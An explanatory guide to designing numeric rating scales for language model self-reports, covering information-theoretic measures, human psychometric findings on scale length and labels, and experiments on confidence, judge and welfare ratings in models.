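# How to design numeric rating scales for language model self-reports

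## What a self-rating is and when it carries information

A self-rating is a number that a language model gives when someone asks it to rate its own state, confidence or preference. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have asked people to rate their moods and attitudes on numbered scales for nearly a century. Researchers and AI companies now ask language models similar questions. A model will nearly always return a number, but whether that number reveals anything about the model depends only partly on the design of the scale.

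### From the question to the number

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) asked small open models, "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" at successive points in ordinary conversations, with an instruction to output only the number. In one conversation, LLaMA 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, was advising a simulated user on moving to a new city with few possessions. After the model's first piece of advice, Martorell's program added the rating question as a new user message.

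The model then computed a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turned these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Digits received 99.9% of the probability on average across the models in the study, and at least 72% in every answer. Several tokens can encode the same digit, such as a 5 with and without a space before it, so the program added their probabilities. It then dropped every token that was not a digit and rescaled the rest. The result was the answer distribution, the probabilities that the model gives to each possible rating just before it answers. The model answered 5. The question and answer existed only in a copy of the conversation, so no later rating could simply repeat an earlier one.

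There are three common ways to get a rating out of an answer distribution. A greedy rating is the one obtained by always taking the most probable next token. A sampled rating is one drawn at random according to the answer distribution, at a stated temperature (a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low). An expected rating is the average of all possible ratings, each weighted by its probability $p(i)$:

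$$E[r] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \, p(i)$$

In the conversation about the move, the expected rating was 5.29. Suppose the model had put 71% of its probability on 5 and 29% on 6. The greedy rating would be 5 and the expected rating would be 5.29 every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would give 5 in about 71 of 100 draws and 6 in the rest.

Two terms from research on human scales also apply here. Ratings are ordinal data, which means their order is meaningful but their spacing may not be equal. For example, the step from 4 to 5 may not represent the same difference in happiness as the step from 8 to 9. The expected rating assumes equal spacing because it averages the digits. A response style is a tendency to use a scale in a certain way regardless of the question, such as agreeing with every statement or choosing extremes.

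### Who asks for such numbers

Developers most often use self-ratings to gauge confidence. They ask a model how sure it is of a factual answer, often as a percentage, so that a person or another program can decide whether to rely on the answer. In the studies Martorell reviews, stated confidence clusters at the high end of the scale and on multiples of five, and it often differs from the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers.

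AI companies also use self-ratings in welfare assessments, where they study whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally and, if so, how it is faring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes automated interviews on 41 questions about the model's circumstances, with about 25 interviews per question. When a question touched on something potentially negative, Anthropic asked for a rating from 1 (highly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (highly positive). Mythos 5.1 averaged 4.41, compared with 4.38 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.66 for Claude Opus 5.

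Anthropic then repeated the interviews with interviewers instructed to lead the model in a positive or a negative direction, and the average rating for Mythos 5.1 differed by 0.69 between the two. Anthropic considers this robust, and the shift is modest on a scale six steps long. But it is more than twice the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so ranking models by these averages requires keeping the interviewer's manner very consistent. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for the next version again contains a welfare assessment.

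In the third use, researchers give models the emotion and personality questionnaires that psychologists give to people, item by item. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted a wellbeing scale that covers topics such as autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life, and checked whether Claude models gave the same answers when the prompt changed but its meaning didn't. The answers generally changed, though not purely at random.

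### Why spread is not information

Ratings must vary to carry information, so a model that answers 7 to everything tells a designer nothing. But it is easy to produce worthless variation, and designers can use two quantities from information theory to distinguish it from useful variation.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of ratings is, in bits. If $p(r)$ is the share of ratings in the set that equal $r$, then

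$$H(R) = -\sum_{r} p(r) \log_2 p(r)$$

Entropy is zero if every rating is the same. It is highest when all options occur equally often, at 3.32 bits for ten digits and 2.81 bits for a 7-point scale.

Mutual information measures how many bits a rating reveals, on average, about a criterion $C$. A criterion is an independent measure of what the model is rating, such as whether an answer was correct. The formula compares how often each rating and each value of the criterion occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

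$$I(R;C) = \sum_{r,c} p(r,c) \log_2 \frac{p(r,c)}{p(r)\,p(c)} = H(R) - H(R \mid C)$$

The last term, $H(R \mid C)$, is the spread that remains in the ratings once the criterion's value is known. Mutual information is therefore the part of the spread that the criterion accounts for.

For example, a model might be in one of two equally likely states, A or B, and might answer on a 0–9 scale in any of four ways.

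| Ratings in state A | Ratings in state B | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 7 | always 7 | 0 | 0 |
| a random digit | a random digit | 3.32 | 0 |
| always 6 | always 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 in 80% of cases, otherwise 7 | 7 in 80% of cases, otherwise 6 | 1 | 0.28 |

The random digits have the largest possible spread, but a reader who sees a 3 should still consider the two states equally likely. The model that alternates between 6 and 7 uses only a fifth of the scale, but its ratings fully identify its state, because telling two equally likely states apart takes only one bit. Adding some noise to this pattern, as in the last row, leaves the entropy at one bit but removes nearly three quarters of the information about the state.

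The mutual information between a rating and anything else can't exceed the rating's entropy, so collapsed ratings can carry little information. For the four states that Martorell first studied in LLaMA 3.2 3B (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), greedy ratings had entropies between 0.03 and 1.1 bits. A rating with 0.03 bits of entropy can carry at most 0.03 bits of information about anything. Raising the entropy lifts this limit but doesn't guarantee that the ratings carry more information. In a later, larger round with eight models, sampled ratings of wellbeing had an entropy of 1.35 bits, while greedy ratings stayed at or below 1.06 bits for every state. But the sampled ratings correlated slightly less with an internal measure of wellbeing than the greedy ones did (0.31 against 0.35).

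Mutual information ignores direction, so a model that outputs 7 when sad and 6 when happy also scores a full bit. Researchers therefore report a rank correlation as well or instead, which is positive only if higher ratings go with higher values of the criterion. Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information, because chance patterns count as information. Random digits from 40 conversations, 20 in each state, will appear to carry about 0.2 bits.

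### What to check a rating against

None of this arithmetic can start without a criterion, and for moods and preferences every available criterion is open to dispute.

Correctness is the cleanest standard for checking a self-rating. If a model rates its confidence in a thousand factual answers, anyone with the answer key can check whether the answers with high ratings are right more often. Good agreement makes the ratings useful in practice, but it does not show that the model has detected its own uncertainty, since a model could do well by recognising which questions look hard. Mood ratings cannot be checked this way because no answer key exists for "how happy are you". Martorell makes this point in choosing to study emotional states, which have no clear truth value outside the model's internals and behaviour.

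When a rating concerns a preference, the model's later behaviour can be used to check it. Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Claude models open-ended questions about what they would like to discuss. They then placed each model in a virtual environment with four rooms of letters: one on its favoured topics, one with coding problems, one with repetitive chores and one with hostile criticism. In some sessions, entering the favoured room cost 20 coins and entering the hostile room cost 2. In others, the hostile room paid 20 coins and the favoured room paid 2. Stated preferences and choices correlated reliably overall, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. The models stated their preferences in words, but the same design would work for numeric ratings.

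The argument for this kind of test is that several independent measures probably track the same thing if they agree across many conditions, while a single measure is easy to dismiss. But the measures may not be independent, because training that teaches a model to profess a love of philosophy may also teach it to enter the philosophy room. Tagliabue and Dung have to assume that the choices reflect the model's goals and not a habit of pleasing people or a safeguard that its developer installed. They treat a mismatch between the model's words and choices as evidence against the measures, which leaves open whether the model has any welfare to measure.

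A third possibility is to compare self-ratings with human ratings, where people read the conversation and judge how happy or interested the assistant seems. Agreement shows that the self-rating matches the impression the text makes on an outsider. That is enough for a model that grades essays, but a self-report should show much more, because a model could arrive at the same rating by rereading the cheerful text it wrote.

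A probe is a direction in a model's internal activations, found by training. Researchers treat the strength of the activations along that direction as a measure of a state. To build a probe for wellbeing, Martorell had a model answer neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, under two system prompts, one that induced a happy manner and one that induced a sad manner. The probe was the difference between the average activations under the two prompts. Researchers can use a probe to measure the state before they ask the model for a rating. They can also steer the model, which means adding the probe's direction to its activations, to see whether its rating changes.

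But the researcher chose the two prompts and named the direction "wellbeing", and the state may not lie along a single direction. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, expected ratings of wellbeing rose over ten turns of conversation while the wellbeing probe stayed flat. Either the ratings rose for some unrelated reason or the probe missed part of the state, and we can't tell which by comparing the two.

Even a perfect match with a perfect criterion would leave one question open, namely how the model arrived at its number. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspection:

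- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer because its training data contained the phrase is accurate without being grounded.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text that the model has already written.
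- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state internally before it puts it into words, so that the report is more than the state spilling over into the output.

Lindsey tested for grounding by inserting the activation pattern of a known concept into Claude models and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. The best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. Without an injection, the standard versions of the models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. If half the trials contained an injection, a yes-or-no report with these rates would carry about 0.11 bits of information out of a possible 1. A "yes" would be nearly conclusive evidence of an injection, but a "no" would only lower the probability of one from 50% to about 44%.

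How many of these criteria a rating must meet depends on its purpose. A confidence rating is useful if it helps a user discard wrong answers, even if it fails on internality. A welfare rating that fails on grounding is useless, however stable it is. In three longer interviews, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 internal documents about its situation, and all three ratings were 5 out of 7. Either a steady state or a fixed habit of answering 5 would produce that result.

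### How far the evidence on scale design carries over

Much of what researchers know about scale design for language models comes from confidence ratings and from judge models, which are language models that rate texts rather than themselves. Researchers can easily check confidence ratings against an answer key and judge models' ratings against human grades, and both standards are widely accepted. Ratings of mood and preference have no such standard, so researchers can only infer that the findings apply to them, and that inference is better supported for some findings than for others.

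Findings about how models produce numbers should carry over fairly well from one kind of self-rating to another, because every rating ends with a choice among number tokens. Some direct evidence supports this. Researchers first documented that confidence ratings bunch on a few values, and Martorell then found the same for emotional states. Greedy ratings in LLaMA 3.2 3B took on average between 1.1 and 3.9 distinct values out of ten, depending on the state.

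Findings about which scale is most accurate are weaker evidence for self-reports, because they measure accuracy as agreement with an answer key or with human graders. A judge model can also read the text it rates, whereas a model rating its own mood may have nothing comparable to consult. Confidence ratings are closer to self-reports of mood because they concern the model itself.

Training adds a problem that mostly does not affect confidence ratings or judging. Developers shape how their models talk about themselves, and the models' answers reflect this. In 93.9% of the interview responses Anthropic analysed, Mythos 5.1 added that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic suspects that this caveat may itself come from the training data, and does not treat it as a sign of advanced self-awareness. For personality questionnaires, Martorell cites Han and colleagues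 (2025), who found that training after the initial text-prediction phase produces stable, human-like self-descriptions that do not match how the models behave. A scale for such questions could therefore score well on the usual tests of consistency and still measure a learned way of speaking.

Direct studies of mood ratings avoid the problem of transfer, but they are few and were rarely designed to compare scales. Martorell's main experiments all used digits from 0 to 9, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic's interviews covered a leading model but always used a 7-point scale. Neither can show how the same model would have answered with more points, other labels or no neutral option.

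## Choosing the number of points and the range

A designer first has to choose how many points a scale has and which numbers it spans. Psychologists have argued about the number of points since the 1920s. They broadly agree that people's ratings improve as a scale grows from two points to about seven, but disagree about what happens beyond seven. Language models don't get bored or lose their place on a page, but they have strong tendencies in how they use numbers, and the few experiments on them suggest using different scales from the ones that suit people.

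### What more points do for people

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students in Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person rated the same five features of the service, such as its promptness, on eleven different scales. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 points and ran from "very poor" to "very good", and people circled a number. On the other scale, they wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again.

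Preston and Colman used the repeat to measure test–retest reliability, the correlation between people's first and second scores. It was 0.88 with two points and 0.86 with three, rose to 0.93 with seven and 0.94 with eight and nine, then fell to 0.92 with eleven and 0.90 with 101. They also checked validity, which is whether ratings measure what they should, by correlating each person's combined ratings with an overall score out of 100 that the person had given the shop or restaurant. This correlation was 0.82 with three points and 0.87 with five, and it never rose above 0.89.

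Only some of these differences are statistically significant. Scales with two or three points were less reliable than scales with six to ten. Above ten points, the only significant drop was from the eight- and nine-point scales to the 101-point scale, where people also wrote a number instead of circling one. The validity correlations did not differ significantly from one another. The overall score was also a rating by the same person on the same questionnaire, so it is a much weaker criterion than an answer key.

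Other researchers have also found drawbacks to very short scales. Østerås, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2008), in *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version*, sent residents of a Norwegian municipality one of two versions of a health questionnaire, and 3,325 replied. People given five points instead of four skipped fewer questions and answered related questions more consistently.

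Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated answers to 30 questions with between two and nine options each. Reliability and validity improved as options were added, but hardly at all beyond seven, and the researchers recommend four to seven options.

Simms and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, randomly assigned 1,358 students to complete a personality questionnaire with between 2 and 11 response options, or with a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark a position. Scales with five options or fewer were less precise, and neither using more than six options nor using the line improved precision further. But correlations with outside criteria did not follow this pattern. In University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), Simms complained that researchers had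 been choosing response options based on "lore".

*Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with another personality questionnaire and two samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Shorter scales generally had a lower Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how well the answers to related questions agree. The difference disappeared with a version of alpha designed for ordinal data. Standard alpha treats the points as evenly spaced, so this assumption may explain some of the apparent benefit of longer scales.

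A newer study, *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), challenges the idea that precision peaks at a moderate number of points. The researchers gave a career-interest test to 3,434 Taiwanese pupils in ten formats, from five points to a continuous line. Averaged over six types of interest, reliability rose from 0.72 with five points to 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. It was still 0.83 with twenty points, but reached 0.87 with 101 and 0.88 with the line. Improvement slowed sharply at about 7.6 points. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underrated continuous scales because they sorted answers into categories before analysing them.

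The researchers gave most formats to different pupils, a whole class at a time, so the comparison depends on how well they linked the groups. They also measured only reliability, not validity.

Yang and colleagues also simulated a test of 61 questions with 200 people, in which moving from three points to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.967 to 0.977. With 11 questions, the same change raised it from 0.810 to 0.856. This matters for anyone who asks a model to rate its happiness only once, because errors on single questions partly cancel out over a long questionnaire but can't when there is only one question.

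### Why the gains run out

Every scale forces people to round. If the points are a distance $w$ apart, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about $w/\sqrt{12}$. People's judgements also waver from one occasion to the next. If that wavering has a standard deviation of $s$, the total error is roughly

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{w^2}{12}}$$

Suppose someone's opinion of a restaurant wavers by 10 on a range of 100. The total error from wavering and rounding is 17.6 with three points, 12.3 with five, 11.1 with seven and 10.4 with eleven. Even with 101 points, it does not fall below 10. Once the steps are small compared with the wavering, finer steps mostly record noise.

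This explains why the gains shrink but not why long scales might do harm. Lozano and colleagues warn that people who can't tell the options apart are likely to introduce new errors when choosing between them. Preston and Colman link their results to the psychologist George Miller's 1956 proposal that people can distinguish only about seven levels of a quantity such as loudness.

People also take shortcuts when a scale has more options than they can use. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (Kutscher and Eid, 2024) describes respondents who ignore surplus options, favour labelled ones or stay within one part of the scale. In the study, 7,042 online workers answered a wellbeing questionnaire twice, once on an assigned scale of 4, 6 or 11 points and once on a scale they chose themselves. When people chose the scale, 55–58% used the options in the ordinary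 way, 12–15 percentage points more than with assigned scales. No single length suits everyone, and *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* (Gries, Berry and colleagues, 2018) found that the best number of options in patient questionnaires also depends on what is being measured.

The arithmetic of rounding applies to any rater, including a language model. Miller's limit describes human perception, and there is no reason to expect the same limit in a model. But models use only a few of the numbers on a long scale, much like the shortcuts Kutscher and Eid describe.

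### What models do with a scale from 0 to 100

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how the rating scale affects the confidence that models state in their answers. Their six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open models LLaMA-4-Maverick, LLaMA-4-Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice general knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

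After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number. The prompt defined the lowest number as "no confidence at all" and the highest as "absolute certainty". Dai and Wang kept this wording and changed only the numbers. They used greedy decoding for all ratings in the main experiment.

On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, in 42.1% of its answers, and was right in 85% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of its answers, but was right in only 79% of those cases.

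Multiples of five made up between 88.7% and 96.5% of the ratings, though they are only 21 of the 101 options. In practice, the models used the 101-point scale as if it had at most 21 points, and they mostly chose the top few.

A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 points, the same number as a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. On the 0 to 20 scale, GPT-5.2 still favoured multiples of five, giving 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 in 61.3% of its ratings on MMLU. If it had simply converted its usual answers from the longer scale, 95 would have become 19 and the pattern of its ratings would have changed little. The model was therefore responding to the numerals themselves as well as to their place on the scale.

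Dai and Wang attribute the habit to how often round numbers occur in training text. In two of the open models, they examined the probabilities the model assigned when producing its rating. Multiples of five received 92–94% of the probability on the 0–100 scale and 67–70% on the 0–20 scale, so the habit is present in the answer distribution and is not an accident of greedy decoding. These results do not establish the cause, because Dai and Wang did not count numbers in the training data.

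### Testing the case for 0–20

Dai and Wang compared five scales: 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. They added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for this comparison. They scored each scale by metacognitive efficiency, which is meant to measure how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, after adjusting for how well it does at the task.

The measure comes from signal detection theory, a body of statistics about telling signals from noise. Its basic quantity, $d'$, expresses how well an observer separates two kinds of case. Meta-$d'$ applies the same idea to confidence and expresses how well the ratings separate the observer's right answers from its wrong ones. Dai and Wang divide the ratings into "high" and "low" at a cut-off and calculate

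$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H_2) - \Phi^{-1}(F_2)$$

Here $H_2$ is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and $F_2$ is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If a model is highly confident in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, meta-$d'$ is $0.84 - (-0.84) = 1.68$. If the two shares are equal, meta-$d'$ is zero.

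Metacognitive efficiency is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. Usually, $d'$ is calculated from the answers to the task, and a ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information that went into the answers. Dai and Wang's formula for $d'$ also uses the confidence ratings, split at another point, so a ratio of 1 does not mean quite the same thing. Their ratio can still rank the scales as long as $d'$ stays about the same across them, and for GPT-5.2 $d'$ stayed close to 2.

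To compare scales of different lengths, they rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. They gave two cut-offs for a high rating, above 0.9 and above 0.95. The table shows their results and how many points on each scale count as high under each cut-off.

| Scale | Efficiency, GPT-5.2 | Efficiency, average of seven models | Points above 0.9 | Points above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
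| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2 | 1 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 5 | 3 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 10 | 5 |

The 0–20 scale had the highest efficiency in all seven models and 0–5 had the lowest. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Dai and Wang report that this advantage was statistically significant in every model.

The 0.9 cut-off affects the scales differently. On a 0–10 scale, a 9 rescales to exactly 0.9, which is not above the cut-off, so only a 10 counts as high. On a 0–20 scale, both 19 and 20 count as high. This difference alone could produce different results from two scales that carry the same information.

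For example, suppose a model is certain of 40% of its right answers, nearly certain of another 40% and less sure of the rest. For its wrong answers, the shares are 15%, 25% and 60%. On the 0–20 scale, the model rates "certain" as 20 and "nearly certain" as 19. Both count as high, so $H_2$ is 80%, $F_2$ is 40% and meta-$d'$ is 1.09. On the 0–10 scale, it rates them as 10 and 9. Only the 10s count as high, so $H_2$ falls to 40%, $F_2$ to 15% and meta-$d'$ to 0.78. The ratings separate right from wrong answers equally well on both scales, so the difference in meta-$d'$ comes only from the position of the cut.

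Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would remove this particular inequality, because 20 would then be the only high rating on the 0–20 scale. In the example, the meta-$d'$ for that scale would also fall to 0.78. Dai and Wang give only one set of figures and don't state which cut-off it uses. Publishing results for both cut-offs would have settled the matter.

The cut-off is a less convincing explanation for the 0–20 scale's advantage over 0–100. Models that favour round numbers mostly choose 95 or 100 at the top of the 0–100 scale. These are equivalent to 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, and all four ratings count as high with a cut-off of 0.9. Some of the advantage over 0–100 may therefore be real, even if the cut-off exaggerates how badly the shorter scales did.

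AUROC would be a better test because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 on average for random ratings and 1 when every right answer is rated above every wrong one. Dai and Wang report values from 0.74 to 0.88, but only for the 0–100 scale, so these values can't confirm that 0–20 is better.

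They do report calibration error for every scale. This measure sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence in each bin and the share of answers that were right. The 0–20 scale also does best on this measure. GPT-5.2's error is 0.05 on 0–20, compared with 0.07 on 0–10 and 0.08 on 0–100. But because the ratings cluster, the result depends heavily on the choice of bins. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's error on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each held the same number of answers, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the same change of bins shrank the gap between the two scales from 0.033 to 0.003. Most of the apparent improvement in calibration therefore comes from how the bins divide the ratings.

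Dai and Wang also checked whether temperature or wording could explain the result. GPT-5.2's advantage of 0.03 on MMLU was the same at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1, and when they told the model to act as a skilled forecaster or reversed the endpoint labels. These checks make it less likely that wording or sampling produced the result, but an uneven cut-off would affect them all.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Dai and Wang report an entropy of 1.42 bits for GPT-5.2's ratings on the 0–100 scale, but the entropy must be at least about 1.85 bits if one value covers 42.1% of the ratings and the top three cover 85.3%. The models' GSM8K scores, between 62% and 78%, also look low for recent models on school maths. Neither problem directly affects the ranking of the scales, but together with the missing cut-off they are good reasons to repeat the experiment before treating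 0–20 as the best choice.

### Raised minimums and unusual ranges

Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. Raising the minimum to 20 made no significant difference, but a minimum of 60 reduced efficiency in all six main models, for example from 0.92 to 0.69 in GPT-5.2. The models did not spread out their ratings to fill the narrower range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings spanned only 3.1% of the 60–100 scale, compared with 7.8% of the full scale.

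The cut-off may exaggerate this drop too. On a scale from 60 to 100, a rating of 95 is only 87.5% of the way up, so it no longer counts as high at a cut-off of 0.9. GPT-5.2's most common rating is 95, so many of its ratings would stop counting as high even if it gave the same numbers as before. Either way, the designer's problem is that the prompt has changed what 95 means and the model may keep using it in the old sense.

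Unusual ranges did not stop models from rounding. On scales of 0–73, 7–79 and 14–86, at least 68% of ratings were still multiples of five, and efficiency fell in every model. On the narrow range 3–38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of ratings fell clearly outside the range, and efficiency dropped to between 0.40 and 0.72. Even changing the maximum from 100 to 97 lowered efficiency by 0.02 in all six models. Removing familiar reference points made the ratings worse, so unusual ranges are a poor way to reduce clustering.

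### Why judge models did best on 0–5

An experiment on judge models appears to contradict Dai and Wang's result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 12 graduate students by having them all rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, with tasks such as judging how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is or how good a summary is. The students rated each set of items on the different scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart.

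Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. An ordinary correlation is perfect if two raters put the items in the same order with the same spacing, even when one always gives higher scores. The intraclass correlation also penalises a difference in level. The version they used splits the variance of the scores into three parts and estimates the share that comes from differences between the items:

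$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is the variance between items, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance between the raters' average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining disagreement. Suppose people give four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.77 because the model's scores are always one point higher.

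The main comparison measured agreement between the 12 people's average ratings and the six models' average ratings. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), which came last in Dai and Wang's experiment, followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

The two experiments used different criteria. Dai and Wang tested whether a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and colleagues tested whether models' scores for other texts matched people's scores. A scale could bring models' scores closer to people's without helping a model detect its own mistakes.

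Li and colleagues also allowed fractional scores on every scale. A rater who uses one decimal place has 51 possible scores between 0 and 5, many more than the 21 whole numbers from 0 to 20. Their experiment therefore compared ranges and did not test whether six points are enough. It offers little support for a whole-number 0–5 scale, which did worst for Dai and Wang.

The overall ranking also does not hold for every benchmark or model. On MT-Bench, where judges grade answers to open-ended requests, 0–10 gave the best agreement (0.570) and 0–100 the worst (0.470). Across the six models, 0–5 clearly did best for three, tied with 0–100 for one, and did worse than 0–100 for two. The overall gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is only 0.013, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

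The human raters may account for part of the poor result for 0–10. Agreement among the six men in the panel was 0.836 on that scale, compared with 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.898 on 0–100, while agreement among the women barely changed between 0–5 and 0–10. When a designer checks a model against human ratings on the same scale, changing the scale also changes the human ratings used for comparison.

A separate part of the study avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on all three scales to a common range and measured how well they agreed. Averaged over the six models, agreement was 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where it was 0.479 for the small model Mistral-7B. Changing only the range of the scale can therefore noticeably change a model's judgements of open-ended material. A question about mood probably resembles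 those judgements more than the clear-cut ones, so it is risky to rescale mood ratings from different studies and compare them directly.

### Choosing a scale for a self-rating

A scale of seven to about twenty points is a sensible place to start for most self-ratings. The human studies give good reasons to avoid scales with fewer than five points. They also suggest that the 7-point scale in Anthropic's welfare interviews loses little precision, especially since Anthropic averages over many interviews. Going above twenty will often add nothing if the model uses only a handful of the points.

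Within that range, 0–9 is practical because every rating is a single digit. A program can read the whole answer distribution at one position in the output, whereas longer numbers may take several tokens. The expected rating can also fall between two digits, which partly makes up for the coarse scale. None of the experiments above compared 0–9 with other ranges, so the reasons for choosing it are convenience and the human results for ten-point scales.

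When the only available output is the text of the answer, a designer can't recover those fractions, so a 0–20 scale becomes more attractive for confidence ratings. A percentage still makes sense if people will read the number as a probability, since in everyday use "19 out of 20" only approximates the meaning of "95% sure". In that case the designer should check which values the model uses before interpreting any average, and correct the reported percentages against an answer key.

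The range should start at 0 or 1, end at a familiar number, and stay the same when the ratings will be used to compare models or follow one model over time. Scales that run from negative to positive numbers raise separate questions about what the numbers mean. A small pilot can then settle the number of points. The designer asks the same questions on two or three candidate scales and compares their AUROC for confidence ratings, or how strongly the ratings correlate with a probe or another criterion for moods. Mutual information is less suitable because small samples inflate it more on scales with more points.

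## Numbering and labelling the points

After choosing how many points a scale has, its designer still has to number and label them. An 11-point scale can run from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. The prompt can define only the two endpoints in words, or every point. Each definition can be as short as a single adjective or as long as a paragraph on what deserves that rating. Experiments with people and with language models show that these choices can change the answers considerably.

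### Questions with one pole or two

The right numbers and labels depend on whether the question is unipolar or bipolar. A unipolar question asks how much there is of one thing, from none to a great deal, such as pain, confidence or the toxicity of an online comment. A bipolar question asks for a position between two opposites with a neutral point in the middle, such as whether a film review is negative or positive. The lowest answer to a unipolar question means that the thing is absent, while on a bipolar question it means that the opposite is present.

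Many everyday words fit both kinds of question. Someone who is "not happy" may feel nothing in particular or may be miserable. Martorell asked models how happy they were "from 0 to 9" without labelling either end, so 0 could have meant no particular feeling or misery. A model in a neutral state could reasonably answer 0 on the first reading and 4 or 5 on the second.

### What negative numbers do to people's answers

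In 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed each person a ladder with 11 rungs, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The rungs were numbered 0 to 10 for some people, chosen at random, and −5 to +5 for the rest. Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of people chose a rung between 0 and 5 on the first ladder, but only 13% chose one of the same six rungs when they were numbered −5 to 0. With both ladders recoded as 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

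Schwarz and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the numbers changed how people understood the words, though people may just dislike giving themselves a negative score. People read "not at all successful" as an absence of success when it is next to 0, but as failure when it is next to −5, because the 0 in the middle then stands for the absence of success. Someone who has done all right in life, without great successes or failures, would then choose a higher point on the −5 to 5 scale without thinking any better of themselves.

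Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, 101 students anonymously rated success in life and happiness in childhood, half for themselves and half for their parents. Negative numbers on the scale raised the average rating of the students' own success from 5.96 to 7.38 and of their parents' success from 7.04 to 8.13. If the students had wanted to look good, the effect should have been larger when they rated themselves, but Schwarz and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between the two groups.

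In the second, 22 students read another person's rating of his satisfaction with his health and estimated how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits on average if he had chosen −4 on the signed scale and 1.0 if he had chosen the equivalent point, 1, on the 0–10 scale. The sample is tiny, but the students had no reason to make themselves look good, and they still took the negative number to mean something worse.

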